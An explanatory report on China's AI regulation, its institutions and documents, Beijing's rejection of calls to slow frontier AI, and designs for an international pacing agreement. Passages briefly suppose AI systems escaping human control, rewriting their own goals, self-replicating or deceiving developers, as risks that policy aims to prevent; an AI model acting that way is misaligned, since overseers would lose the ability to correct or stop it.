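# The Chinese government's stance on AI regulation, its role in the AI industry, and the prospects for an agreement to slow frontier AI

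## Who decides AI policy in China, and what a pacing agreement would be

Companies in China and the United States build the most capable AI systems. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 35 notable models from Chinese institutions in 2025 and 59 from American ones, Mint reported. China has an unusually large body of AI rules. Since 2022 its regulators have set rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic voices and faces, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-made content. The government is also pushing factories, hospitals, schools and its own offices to use AI. Its AI Plus programme aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

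In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Beijing rejected the idea, although its minister of state security had just published an essay on the dangers of AI. He named six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. China regulates AI services strictly but also wants its industry to advance quickly. Strict regulation alone does little to show whether China could join an agreement to slow frontier development, because a government can control what a chatbot tells the public without limiting how capable the next model is.

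A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot recall the copies. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors.

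### Who does what

The Communist Party sets the direction, and state bodies turn it into plans and rules. The fullest recent account of this system is Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Sheehan writes that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines and through Party committees inside state organs. He also warns that outsiders know little about the bureaucratic turf wars and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

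At the top stand Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, whose members lead many of the Party commissions that oversee whole policy fields. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans, including the national AI plan of 2017 and AI Plus. In remarks that China's State Council published in February 2026, Li asked officials to coordinate data, computing power and electricity for AI, and also to improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines. Below the State Council, several bodies share the detailed work:

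- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most of the binding AI rules. It runs the filing procedure, in which a provider submits a generative AI service for security review before offering it to the public.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, leads AI Plus and has a large part in computing and data infrastructure.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses, co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them.
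- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds major national projects.
- The Ministry of Commerce deals with export controls.
- The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

The CAC is both a Party office and a state agency. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) lists it among the eight bodies behind the document under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. The CAC is therefore close to the top leadership, but Sheehan describes it as an inward-looking body that developed by policing online content and has little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials.

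Influence among these bodies has shifted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the science ministry coordinated the 2017 plan, while the CAC had only a marginal role. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though it never announced this. If he is right, a proposal to slow AI down would pass through a ministry mainly responsible for economic growth.

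The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passes laws mostly through its Standing Committee. It is not an independent check on the Party. Article 3 of the NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places legislation under Party leadership, and the Standing Committee's annual work plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), extends that leadership to every stage of lawmaking. The Standing Committee also ratifies treaties, so a pacing agreement that the leadership wanted would be very unlikely to fail there, whereas one might fail in the US Senate.

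Sheehan thinks the natural lead for AI talks with Washington is He Lifeng, a vice-premier and former NDRC chief who already handles economic talks with the US Treasury. The other strong candidate is the Foreign Ministry, whose arms control department coordinates its AI work. Sheehan sees a recurring problem in this choice, because the officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while more powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to talk.

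### Which documents bind

Chinese AI documents differ greatly in legal force, and their titles are a poor guide to it. The Legislation Law ranks the Constitution highest, followed by laws, the State Council's administrative regulations, and the rules of individual ministries. Standards are governed by a separate law, the Standardization Law, which makes some compulsory and others voluntary. The Legislation Law's ranking does not include frameworks or Party guidelines.

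| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; yields only to the Constitution | Cybersecurity Law, whose Article 20 covers AI |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; yields to laws | Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services |
| Ministry measures | CAC and other ministries, often jointly | Binding; yield to laws and administrative regulations | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
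| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Binding on technical details | Labelling method for AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended standard | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule makes it a condition | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Framework | Technical bodies under the CAC | Advice | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Party guideline | Central Committee of the Party | None over companies; sets political direction for officials | Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan |

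Two of the examples have "Measures" in their titles but rank differently, because the State Council issues one and ministries issue the other. A high-ranking law also doesn't necessarily impose heavy duties. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law tells the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* finds no detailed compliance obligations in it. The article does provide a statutory basis for later rules.

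That basis matters because Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars a ministry from adding to anyone's obligations without grounds in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. The CAC therefore could not ban large training runs on its own authority. But a State Council order would be a sufficient basis for a ban, so China would not have to wait for a new statute.

Documents at the bottom of the table can also lead to binding requirements. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which two bodies under the CAC published in 2025, discussed extreme risks such as loss of control at length but placed no obligations on companies. However, Sheehan reports that its list of risks now guides the development of batches of technical standards, and the CAC's compulsory pre-release tests rely on such standards. Courts would not apply Party guidelines to a developer, but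 ministries and legislators take their agenda from them. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao 2026) summarises one example, the Central Committee's recommendations for the 2026–30 plan, which call for ethical guidelines and security measures in science and technology.

China has discussed a general AI law for years, but the law is still only an intention. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and dropped it in 2025, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. In the preface to its 2026 plan, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. But there is no AI law among the 14 bills the plan schedules for the legislature or the further bills it lists as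 in preparation.

### Regulating, promoting and owning

"State intervention" in Chinese AI can mean that the state regulates companies, promotes their industry, or owns and directs them. Regulation sets rules for what companies may and may not do, as in the generative AI measures. Promotion gives companies money, customers, infrastructure or political favour. The AI Plus opinions are an example of promotion, since their aim is to integrate AI "across all industries and areas of the economy and society" (translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

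Ownership gives the government further control, because an owner can give orders without writing a rule. China National Data Group, a company meant to develop the country's data resources, launched in October 2026, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). The state-assets commission supervises it for the State Council, while the National Data Administration still makes data policy, as The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* explains. In February, the commission's chairman told centrally owned companies to act as key providers of AI computing infrastructure, according to Ren's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). He could not, as an owner, give that instruction to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two of the best-known Chinese model developers, because both are private.

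In a slowdown, a regulator could forbid a training run, a promoter could withhold subsidised computing, and an owner could tell a state data centre to refuse the job. Evidence that Beijing is strong in one of these roles does not show that it is strong in the others. A government can also use these powers in opposite directions, as the new five-year plan does. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the plan proposes to "explore" artificial general intelligence, and Ben Murphy of CSET points to its promise to give leading companies "greater autonomy" in choosing technical routes.

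In the same forum, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang points to what the plan calls "trigger-based regulation," in which officials let a technology advance and step in quickly once concrete risks emerge. A pacing agreement would instead require its signatories to restrain models that do not exist yet, to prevent harms that nobody has seen.

### What a pacing agreement would limit

A pacing agreement is an agreement between states to limit how fast frontier models are developed. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows. An agreement would loosen this limit on slowing alone, because China would slow too. It could take several forms, which would affect the leading country and the one behind it differently.

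Under a pause, both sides stop advancing the frontier for a time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the conditions under which such a deal would last. Cooperation can continue as long as each country gains at least as much from it as it loses through the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier increasingly quickly, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts through month 18.9, a figure that depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast. The same problem would arise in any pause that doesn't limit the growth of computing power.

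A capability ceiling forbids models that can do certain things, such as carry out AI research without human help. A country that is behind could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling, so one set at or above the present frontier would let China catch up. The difficulty is that both governments would need to agree on how to test models and trust the results.

A proportional slowdown cuts each side's rate of progress by the same fraction. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and both countries halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China would now need fourteen months to cover it. The formula sounds even-handed, and it would stretch the American lead in calendar time. (This ignores whatever China learns by following American work.)

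A compute cap limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). It is the most developed of the four designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, so the cap would prohibit training runs of a size that a Chinese company has already completed. The treaty would also ban clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues concede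 that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

A cap alone slows progress without stopping it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better algorithms and training data would keep improving the models that fit under the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research. Under the restrictions described in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), companies would have to end frontier capabilities research but could, for instance, keep serving their existing models. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, limits on training would come too late, and inspectors would also have to monitor what chips are running.

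The parties would also need terms for ending the agreement. Finke reviewed eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specifies conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. He proposes a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

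Much of what diplomats discuss as AI safety falls outside this definition. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is a line for reporting serious accidents, and both countries could use it faithfully without slowing development. Shared methods for testing models don't limit the speed of development either. Nor does a longer wait before release, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* excludes from pacing because capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, do count as pacing.

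A country can adopt a safety test it finds useful, whatever its rival does. Under a pacing agreement, each side's restraint depends on the other's, so each government must also believe that the other will hold back. Sheehan, who favours talks on testing, doubts that the two governments will soon reach deals of the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too."

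## Beijing's official position: regulate AI, but do not slow it

Since April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Foreign Ministry and the minister of state security have each set out the government's view of AI and its dangers. They argue that China needs the technology, that the state can manage the risks while development continues, and that no single country or company should write the rules. None has offered to limit the pace of Chinese development in exchange for American restraint.

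### The Foreign Ministry's two replies

Much of Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, published on 12 September 2026, concerned China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), he warned that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers.

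On Monday a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about both the slowdown and the supposed danger of a Chinese lead. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "spreading various threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the state news agency Xinhua's Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026). Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), translated the phrase as "fear-mongering" and omitted the part of the question about China's lead.

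The Chinese phrase Guo used means "spreading threat narratives of all kinds", which could refer equally to warnings about AI or to descriptions of China as the threat. An English reader would assume the first. Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University leans towards the second in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, a report on the replies in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. He said China does care about the risks of AI models but objects when outsiders treat its AI development as a threat. However, the agency's own Chinese headline narrows the phrase to "AI threat narratives", so the Chinese wording doesn't settle the matter.

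Bloomberg sent a follow-up question after the next day's briefing, according to 观察者网's *事关AI风险，中方再回应：注意到美国业界人士的言论* (2026). Bloomberg asked for the ministry's specific view of a slowdown and how China assessed the risk of someone using AI to make biological weapons. Guo's tone was milder this time. According to the Chinese text in 第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险* (2026), he said that the faster AI develops, the more firmly governments must fix its direction, the more precisely they must judge the degree of regulation, and the more promptly they must improve safeguards against loss of control. He also pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before. He did not say how China assesses the biological weapons risk or whether China would slow down.

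The same three points appear in the same order near the end of Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) calls for AI that serves humanity, oversight that is "precise and effective", and constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control". The ministry therefore answered Amodei by restating a policy that Xi had set out two months before Amodei's essay. Xi and the ministry both treated the speed of AI as a fact to which regulation must adapt, not as something governments could choose. Most of the press called this a rejection, which is reasonable, but Beijing has not flatly refused.

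### Why China says it needs AI

The government's case starts from China's weaknesses. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. Such sessions, at which an outside expert briefs the leaders, often signal their priorities. Xi told the members that China's overall strength in AI had leapt forward but still had shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies. He wanted the country to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build AI hardware and software under its own control. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints the Chinese beside an English translation.

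Translations differ in how ambitious they make this sound. CSIS translates Xi as wanting China to "take the lead and gain an advantage", while CSET summarizes him as stressing the importance of "achieving superiority". The Chinese word, 优势, can mean either "advantage" or "superiority". On both readings, Xi was telling officials to close a gap that a freeze would have left open.

Growth is the other half of the argument. In Shanghai Xi called AI a new engine of world economic growth and valued the core industries of China's "smart economy" at no less than 1 trillion yuan. He presented AI as a way to upgrade old industries as well as to create new ones, so a slowdown would, in his terms, cost far more than the revenue of a few model developers. (That only follows if factories need better models than they already have. Xi didn't separate the spread of existing AI from progress at the frontier.)

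Foreign commentators often also mention sovereignty. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, for example, used the phrase "core capability of national sovereignty" in a Guardian report quoted by the Greek news site Enikos. Chinese officials more often say "self-reliance". China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative uses "sovereignty" in a narrower sense. The Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, asks companies that sell AI abroad to obey the laws of the countries they sell in, and opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate another country's public opinion.

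State Security Minister Chen Yixin made a security argument for speed in a 13 September article in 中国网信, a magazine on internet policy. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) carries long extracts. Chen lists six risks. The fourth is technological monopoly, and he writes that "certain countries" use trade blacklists, technology controls and closed-source products to keep others away from advanced equipment. The second is cyberattack. He writes that two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a stage at which some states can find software vulnerabilities in bulk and automatically chain them into attacks, and he sees a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure.

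An official who thinks this way sees falling behind as a danger in itself. If foreign models can find the holes in Chinese networks, China will want equally good models to find and close them first. Chen doesn't say this outright, but his proposals suggest it. He wants more research on AI chips, development frameworks and application software, as well as more monitoring, according to 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*.

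### Real risks, managed by supervision

Chen groups the risks of AI under six headings, starting with political security. He writes that AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June 2026, and that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also lists cyberattacks, monopoly, the theft and leaking of secrets, the strain on social governance from opaque algorithms and poisoned data, and the transformation of warfare, for which he cites the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. Loss of control over AI is not one of his headings, although Xi and Guo both mention it.

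Most of these harms come from people misusing existing systems. Pausing the training of larger models would not remove deepfakes or stop a Chinese employee from pasting confidential documents into a foreign chatbot, but supervision might. This is the best reason in the official case for preferring regulation to a slowdown, and it is a good one for the harms Chen lists. It is much weaker for dangers that only a more capable model would create.

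聯合新聞網's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* reports that Chen's first remedy is Party leadership, under the slogans that the Party controls the internet and the Party controls data. He also asks for cooperation across ministries, a national monitoring platform and regular guidance for companies and officials on risks. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, adds that he wants stronger supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military applications. A government would need to monitor computing infrastructure closely to cap training runs, but Chen does not propose a cap.

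Under his fifth risk, he concedes that existing laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms frequently lag in practice, a point that China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) put in its subheading. Beijing wants to speed up lawmaking rather than make the technology wait for it. At the Politburo session, Xi told officials to "hasten" the writing of laws, policies and ethical standards, and to build a system for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The claim that AI risks are governable therefore depends partly on institutions that China is still building.

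When officials specify limits on AI, they mostly mean limits on its use. Guo spoke of application norms and of preventing abuse. A researcher at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, said in a Barron's article republished by Mint that regulators are extending governance deeper into fields such as healthcare and education, and that the rules are meant to support deployment there.

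Developers have some duties too. In the English text of the 2023 initiative, the Chinese Foreign Ministry calls for risk-based testing and says that "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable and keep it under human control. But it doesn't specify how explainable or predictable a model must be before its developer may go on to the next one.

### Development and security

The 2023 initiative also calls for equal emphasis on development and security (发展和安全并重), a formula that runs through all these statements. Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the same point in March 2024, when he said that countries should embrace new opportunities but that "brakes should be checked before setting off", in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English translation. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine steed that gallops "with both speed and stability".

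The second half of the formula, 安全, means both safety and security, and official translators switch between the two. In PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), Guo promises in one sentence to hold "the bottom line of security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", using 安全 both times. The word can cover a model that escapes its operators, a hacked power grid or a rumour about the Party leadership, and Chen's list suggests that the security ministry puts such rumours first. An American negotiator who hears that China gives AI safety equal weight should ask which meaning the speaker intends.

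Equal emphasis also gives officials no rule for when the two aims conflict. Officials usually say that the two don't conflict. In the Barron's article, Lu Wei, vice-chairman of an industry association that the CAC supervises, said that high-level security "does not constrain innovation—it safeguards innovation."

The record doesn't fully support him. According to the same article, Matt Sheehan has found that China's testing requirements at first delayed some model launches and pushed some companies away from generative AI. The article doesn't name the companies or say how long the delays lasted, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, a company that postponed a launch to pass a security test innovated less that month, whatever it gained afterwards.

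A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Sheehan cites China as proof that well-made regulation leaves companies free to compete and win, and the article cites Stanford's judgement that the gap in model performance between the two countries had "effectively closed". Clear rules may also save a company from building a business on something that Beijing later forbids. But China's success under regulation doesn't show that regulation didn't hold its companies back. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have fared without the tests, and the companies that gave up on generative AI don't appear in any count of successful models. Compliance costs may also favour rich incumbents such as Alibaba and Tencent over smaller competitors.

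The delays also show that Beijing has accepted slower releases when it cared enough about a risk, even though its officials claim that security requires no sacrifice. But it set the terms itself, and the delays came when products were due to reach the public. A pacing agreement would require Beijing to slow down earlier, during training, and partly to address a foreign government's fears.

### Who may set the rules

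In Shanghai, Xi called AI "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and argued that its governance must therefore be shared too. He wanted a framework based on consensus, an important role for the United Nations, and help for poorer countries to build their own AI. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The obvious target is the American chip controls, though he named nobody. China had already opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development in its 2023 initiative.

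This is a fair point, because Amodei proposed a global slowdown together with measures meant to keep China behind, and no government would readily accept safety rules from a rival that was also restricting its supply of chips. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper with a combative editorial line, went further and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The ministry's language was more general. Global Times (2026) reported that its spokesperson Mao Ning had said in June that AI "is not the exclusive domain of major powers".

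In his second reply, Guo said, in the English that PTI quotes, "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own". That wording rules out an American plan imposed on everyone but leaves room for a joint American and Chinese one. The Chinese, 仅靠个别国家或企业难以形成行之有效的解决方案, is less clear about a bilateral deal. 个别 can mean "individual", but also "a few" or "certain", so the sentence can mean that effective solutions are hard to reach if the world relies on only a handful of countries. On that reading, Guo was casting doubt on a two-country agreement as well. The Chinese is also softer than the English, because he called such solutions difficult, not impossible.

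Despite this principle, Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue with Washington at the September summit. A foreign reporter afterwards asked Guo whether China was changing its position, because the new arrangement seemed closer to the narrow, safety-centred approach that the United States preferred. According to 中評社's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通*, he answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was "at the same time" willing to communicate with the American side. He presented the bilateral talks as an addition to the UN process but did not say which would take precedence if the two conflicted.

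Insisting on the UN would be a serious obstacle to a pacing agreement. The most capable developers are in two countries, while most UN members have no frontier developer to restrain and want more access to AI. A framework that needed broad consensus would take a long time and would probably focus more on capacity-building than on limits on training. China might favor the UN out of conviction or because it offers a respectable way to postpone harder talks, and its public statements are consistent with either motive.

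### Human control without a limit

China's closest official language to a restriction on frontier AI is that AI must always remain under human control. The phrase appeared in the 2023 initiative, and Wang repeated it in 2024, adding that AI must become steadily more interpretable and predictable. Xi used it in Shanghai, and again when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. There he said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Xi made this offer even though the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days earlier, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected.

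In July he had presented human control to the whole world as a common duty, and in November he repeated the point to the American president as something for their two governments to coordinate. Both times he called for human control without naming a capability that no model should have, a limit on the computing power used in a training run, or a speed at which development should proceed.

The phrase is more concrete in military matters. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a Defence Ministry spokesperson said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. An inspector could at least ask who has the authority to fire a given weapon, but it is far less clear what to ask about a general-purpose model. Human control might require a working off-switch, a person who approves each important action, or proof that the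 model will not deceive its developers. China could sincerely claim to meet the off-switch requirement while training models as large and as fast as it liked.

These statements could also be read more strictly. If AI must *always* stay under human control, nobody should build a system that people could not control, and Wang's remark about checking the brakes suggests checking them before setting off. A Chinese negotiator who wanted a capability ceiling could use these words to defend it at home without contradicting Xi. But an official who opposed a ceiling could also quote them and claim that China's safeguards are already adequate.

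## Chinese advisers and scholars on how far the state should go

Chinese officials want AI to stay under human control, but they have not said which systems would be too dangerous to build. One of their senior advisers has proposed an answer, and another has explained why it would be hard to apply in time. Legal scholars disagree about whether China needs one comprehensive AI law and how liable developers should be for harm.

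### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December 2026 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore held a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Senior Chinese speakers there rejected earlier calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper relaying a South China Morning Post report. Gao argued that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry and should focus on making AI trustworthy. He said any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or independently rewrite their own goals.

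Gao has closer ties to the government than the forum's other Chinese speakers on this question. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen, sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, and briefed the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI. So his opinion probably reaches decision-makers, and it is consistent with what the Foreign Ministry said in September. But he is an adviser, not a spokesman, and his laboratory trains large models, so a limit on training would restrict his own work.

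The exception he allows is a rough capability ceiling. How much it would restrict depends on what counts as a design limit. General-purpose models regularly do things their developers never planned, so read literally, the rule would cover nearly every frontier model. If Gao only meant systems that break out of their safeguards, the rule might not apply to anything until something had already gone wrong. And a system that automates research on its own successor, as its developers intended, would stay within its design limits. That is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to limit the speed of and which took up much of the discussion in Hong Kong.

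Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a regulator applying Gao's rule could not rely on what a developer promises before training starts. It would have to test models during training and stop some that would have turned out harmless. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and in 2019 the science ministry made him chair of its expert committee on AI governance. Officials listen to him, but he has no power to write rules.

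Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation, and called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable natural force. He also urged mandatory incident reporting. For the new channel between Washington and Beijing, he said, the two governments should agree on what an AI accident is and which incidents each must report.

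The aviation comparison works well for incident reporting, because investigating one crash can prevent the next. But it also supports more state control than Gong seemed to want, since aviation authorities approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Accident reports also help little against a danger that first appears in a more capable model, because there would be no earlier accident to learn from.

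Gong's link to the government is looser than Gao's. He is executive director of the Chinese Institute for New Generation AI Development Strategies at Nankai University, a state university, and he explains Chinese policy to foreign audiences. According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), he presented AI Plus at Davos in January as a plan for spreading and adopting AI rather than developing artificial general intelligence. A country with that priority could slow frontier development somewhat and lose less than one racing to build the most capable system. Gong didn't draw this conclusion in Hong Kong, where he objected mainly to who would set the pace.

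The forum was an academic event, and the remarks reported from it aren't a new official position. Xinhua's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), the state agency's report of the same day, did not mention the dispute over a slowdown. It quoted Harry Shum, chairman of the host university's council, who wanted broad principles turned into clear legal frameworks, defined responsibilities and practical standards.

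### Scientists who want firmer limits

Some of China's best-known scientists have gone much further than Gao. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in Science in 2024, argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and should be able to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote the paper with colleagues including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who also works at Tsinghua; and Xue Lan.

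In March 2024 Yao also signed a statement on AI red lines at a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Gao might well accept it, since he too singles out systems that change themselves. The main disagreement is over what the state should do while nobody can tell whether a model is near that line. The Science paper called for the state to have the power to stop development at that point, whereas Gao worries more about restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary.

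Yao has authority as a scientist, but he doesn't run a regulator, and Beijing has not adopted the licensing system he and his co-authors proposed. Xue's signature is more politically significant because it shows that a scholar can publicly support giving the government power to halt AI development and still chair an official committee, though it doesn't show that ministers agree with him.

These scientists do not seem to have persuaded the wider Chinese AI field. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that proposals framed around loss of control were unlikely to win support in China. Its analysts expected more from joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This is an outside impression of one conference, but the security minister's September list of risks also dealt mainly with misuse.

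### The AI law that keeps being promised

A comprehensive AI law would be the obvious place for a power to license or halt frontier models. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on one, a few months after ChatGPT's release, as DigiChina noted at the time. It listed a draft for two years, then dropped the draft in 2025 and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI" (translated by Geopolitechs).

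Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, denied in the official newspaper Legal Daily that this was a retreat. Zhang argued that the government wanted to coordinate a top-level AI law with laws on data, algorithms and particular industries, and pointed out that other bills, including the Stamp Tax Law and a revision of the Company Law, had dropped out of annual plans and still become law. That is a reasonable warning against reading too much into one year's list, but Zhang chose examples that eventually passed, so they reveal little about how often dropped bills come back.

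Official language on AI legislation became stronger in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to accelerate *research* on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports that Zhao Leji, the chairman of the NPC Standing Committee, also spoke of stepping up research. The State Council's May plan went further and promised comprehensive legislation. The same sentence, translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), also covers separate legislation on computing power, algorithms and supply chain security.

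The legislature, which would have to pass the law, was more cautious than the State Council and had not committed to a timetable. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) quotes the Standing Committee's plan, published on the same day as the State Council's. Under the plan, the relevant bodies are to research and draft AI legislation promptly, and deliberation will be arranged as circumstances allow. The Standing Committee had used almost the same words in 2025, so only the State Council had raised its ambition.

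Since then the planning ministry, the NDRC, has said that work on an AI law will speed up. Its spokesperson Jiang Yi said so on 31 July, according to Tang (2026), in *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法), as the business outlet Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, which includes training, so the standards could in principle apply to a model before its release. But Wang did not propose slowing AI development, and Jiang spoke at a press conference that celebrated growth of more than 30% in AI-related industries.

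Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). It passed no AI law, and China still had none in December.

### Why some jurists prefer separate rules

Many Chinese jurists see no rush to pass a unified AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China should first legislate field by field and write a unified law once conditions are ripe. The academy reports to the State Council, so his view carries more weight than an ordinary professor's, though the academy's scholars don't all agree.

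Zhi gave three reasons. China already knows how to write short, narrow rules quickly, and he thinks these have worked. Industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them might contain little beyond vague principles. And court cases, local laws and pilot schemes can give national legislators useful experience. He said legislators need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how existing supervision works in practice before they write a general law. He set out priorities for the next three to five years, which suggests he doesn't expect a unified law to settle these matters soon.

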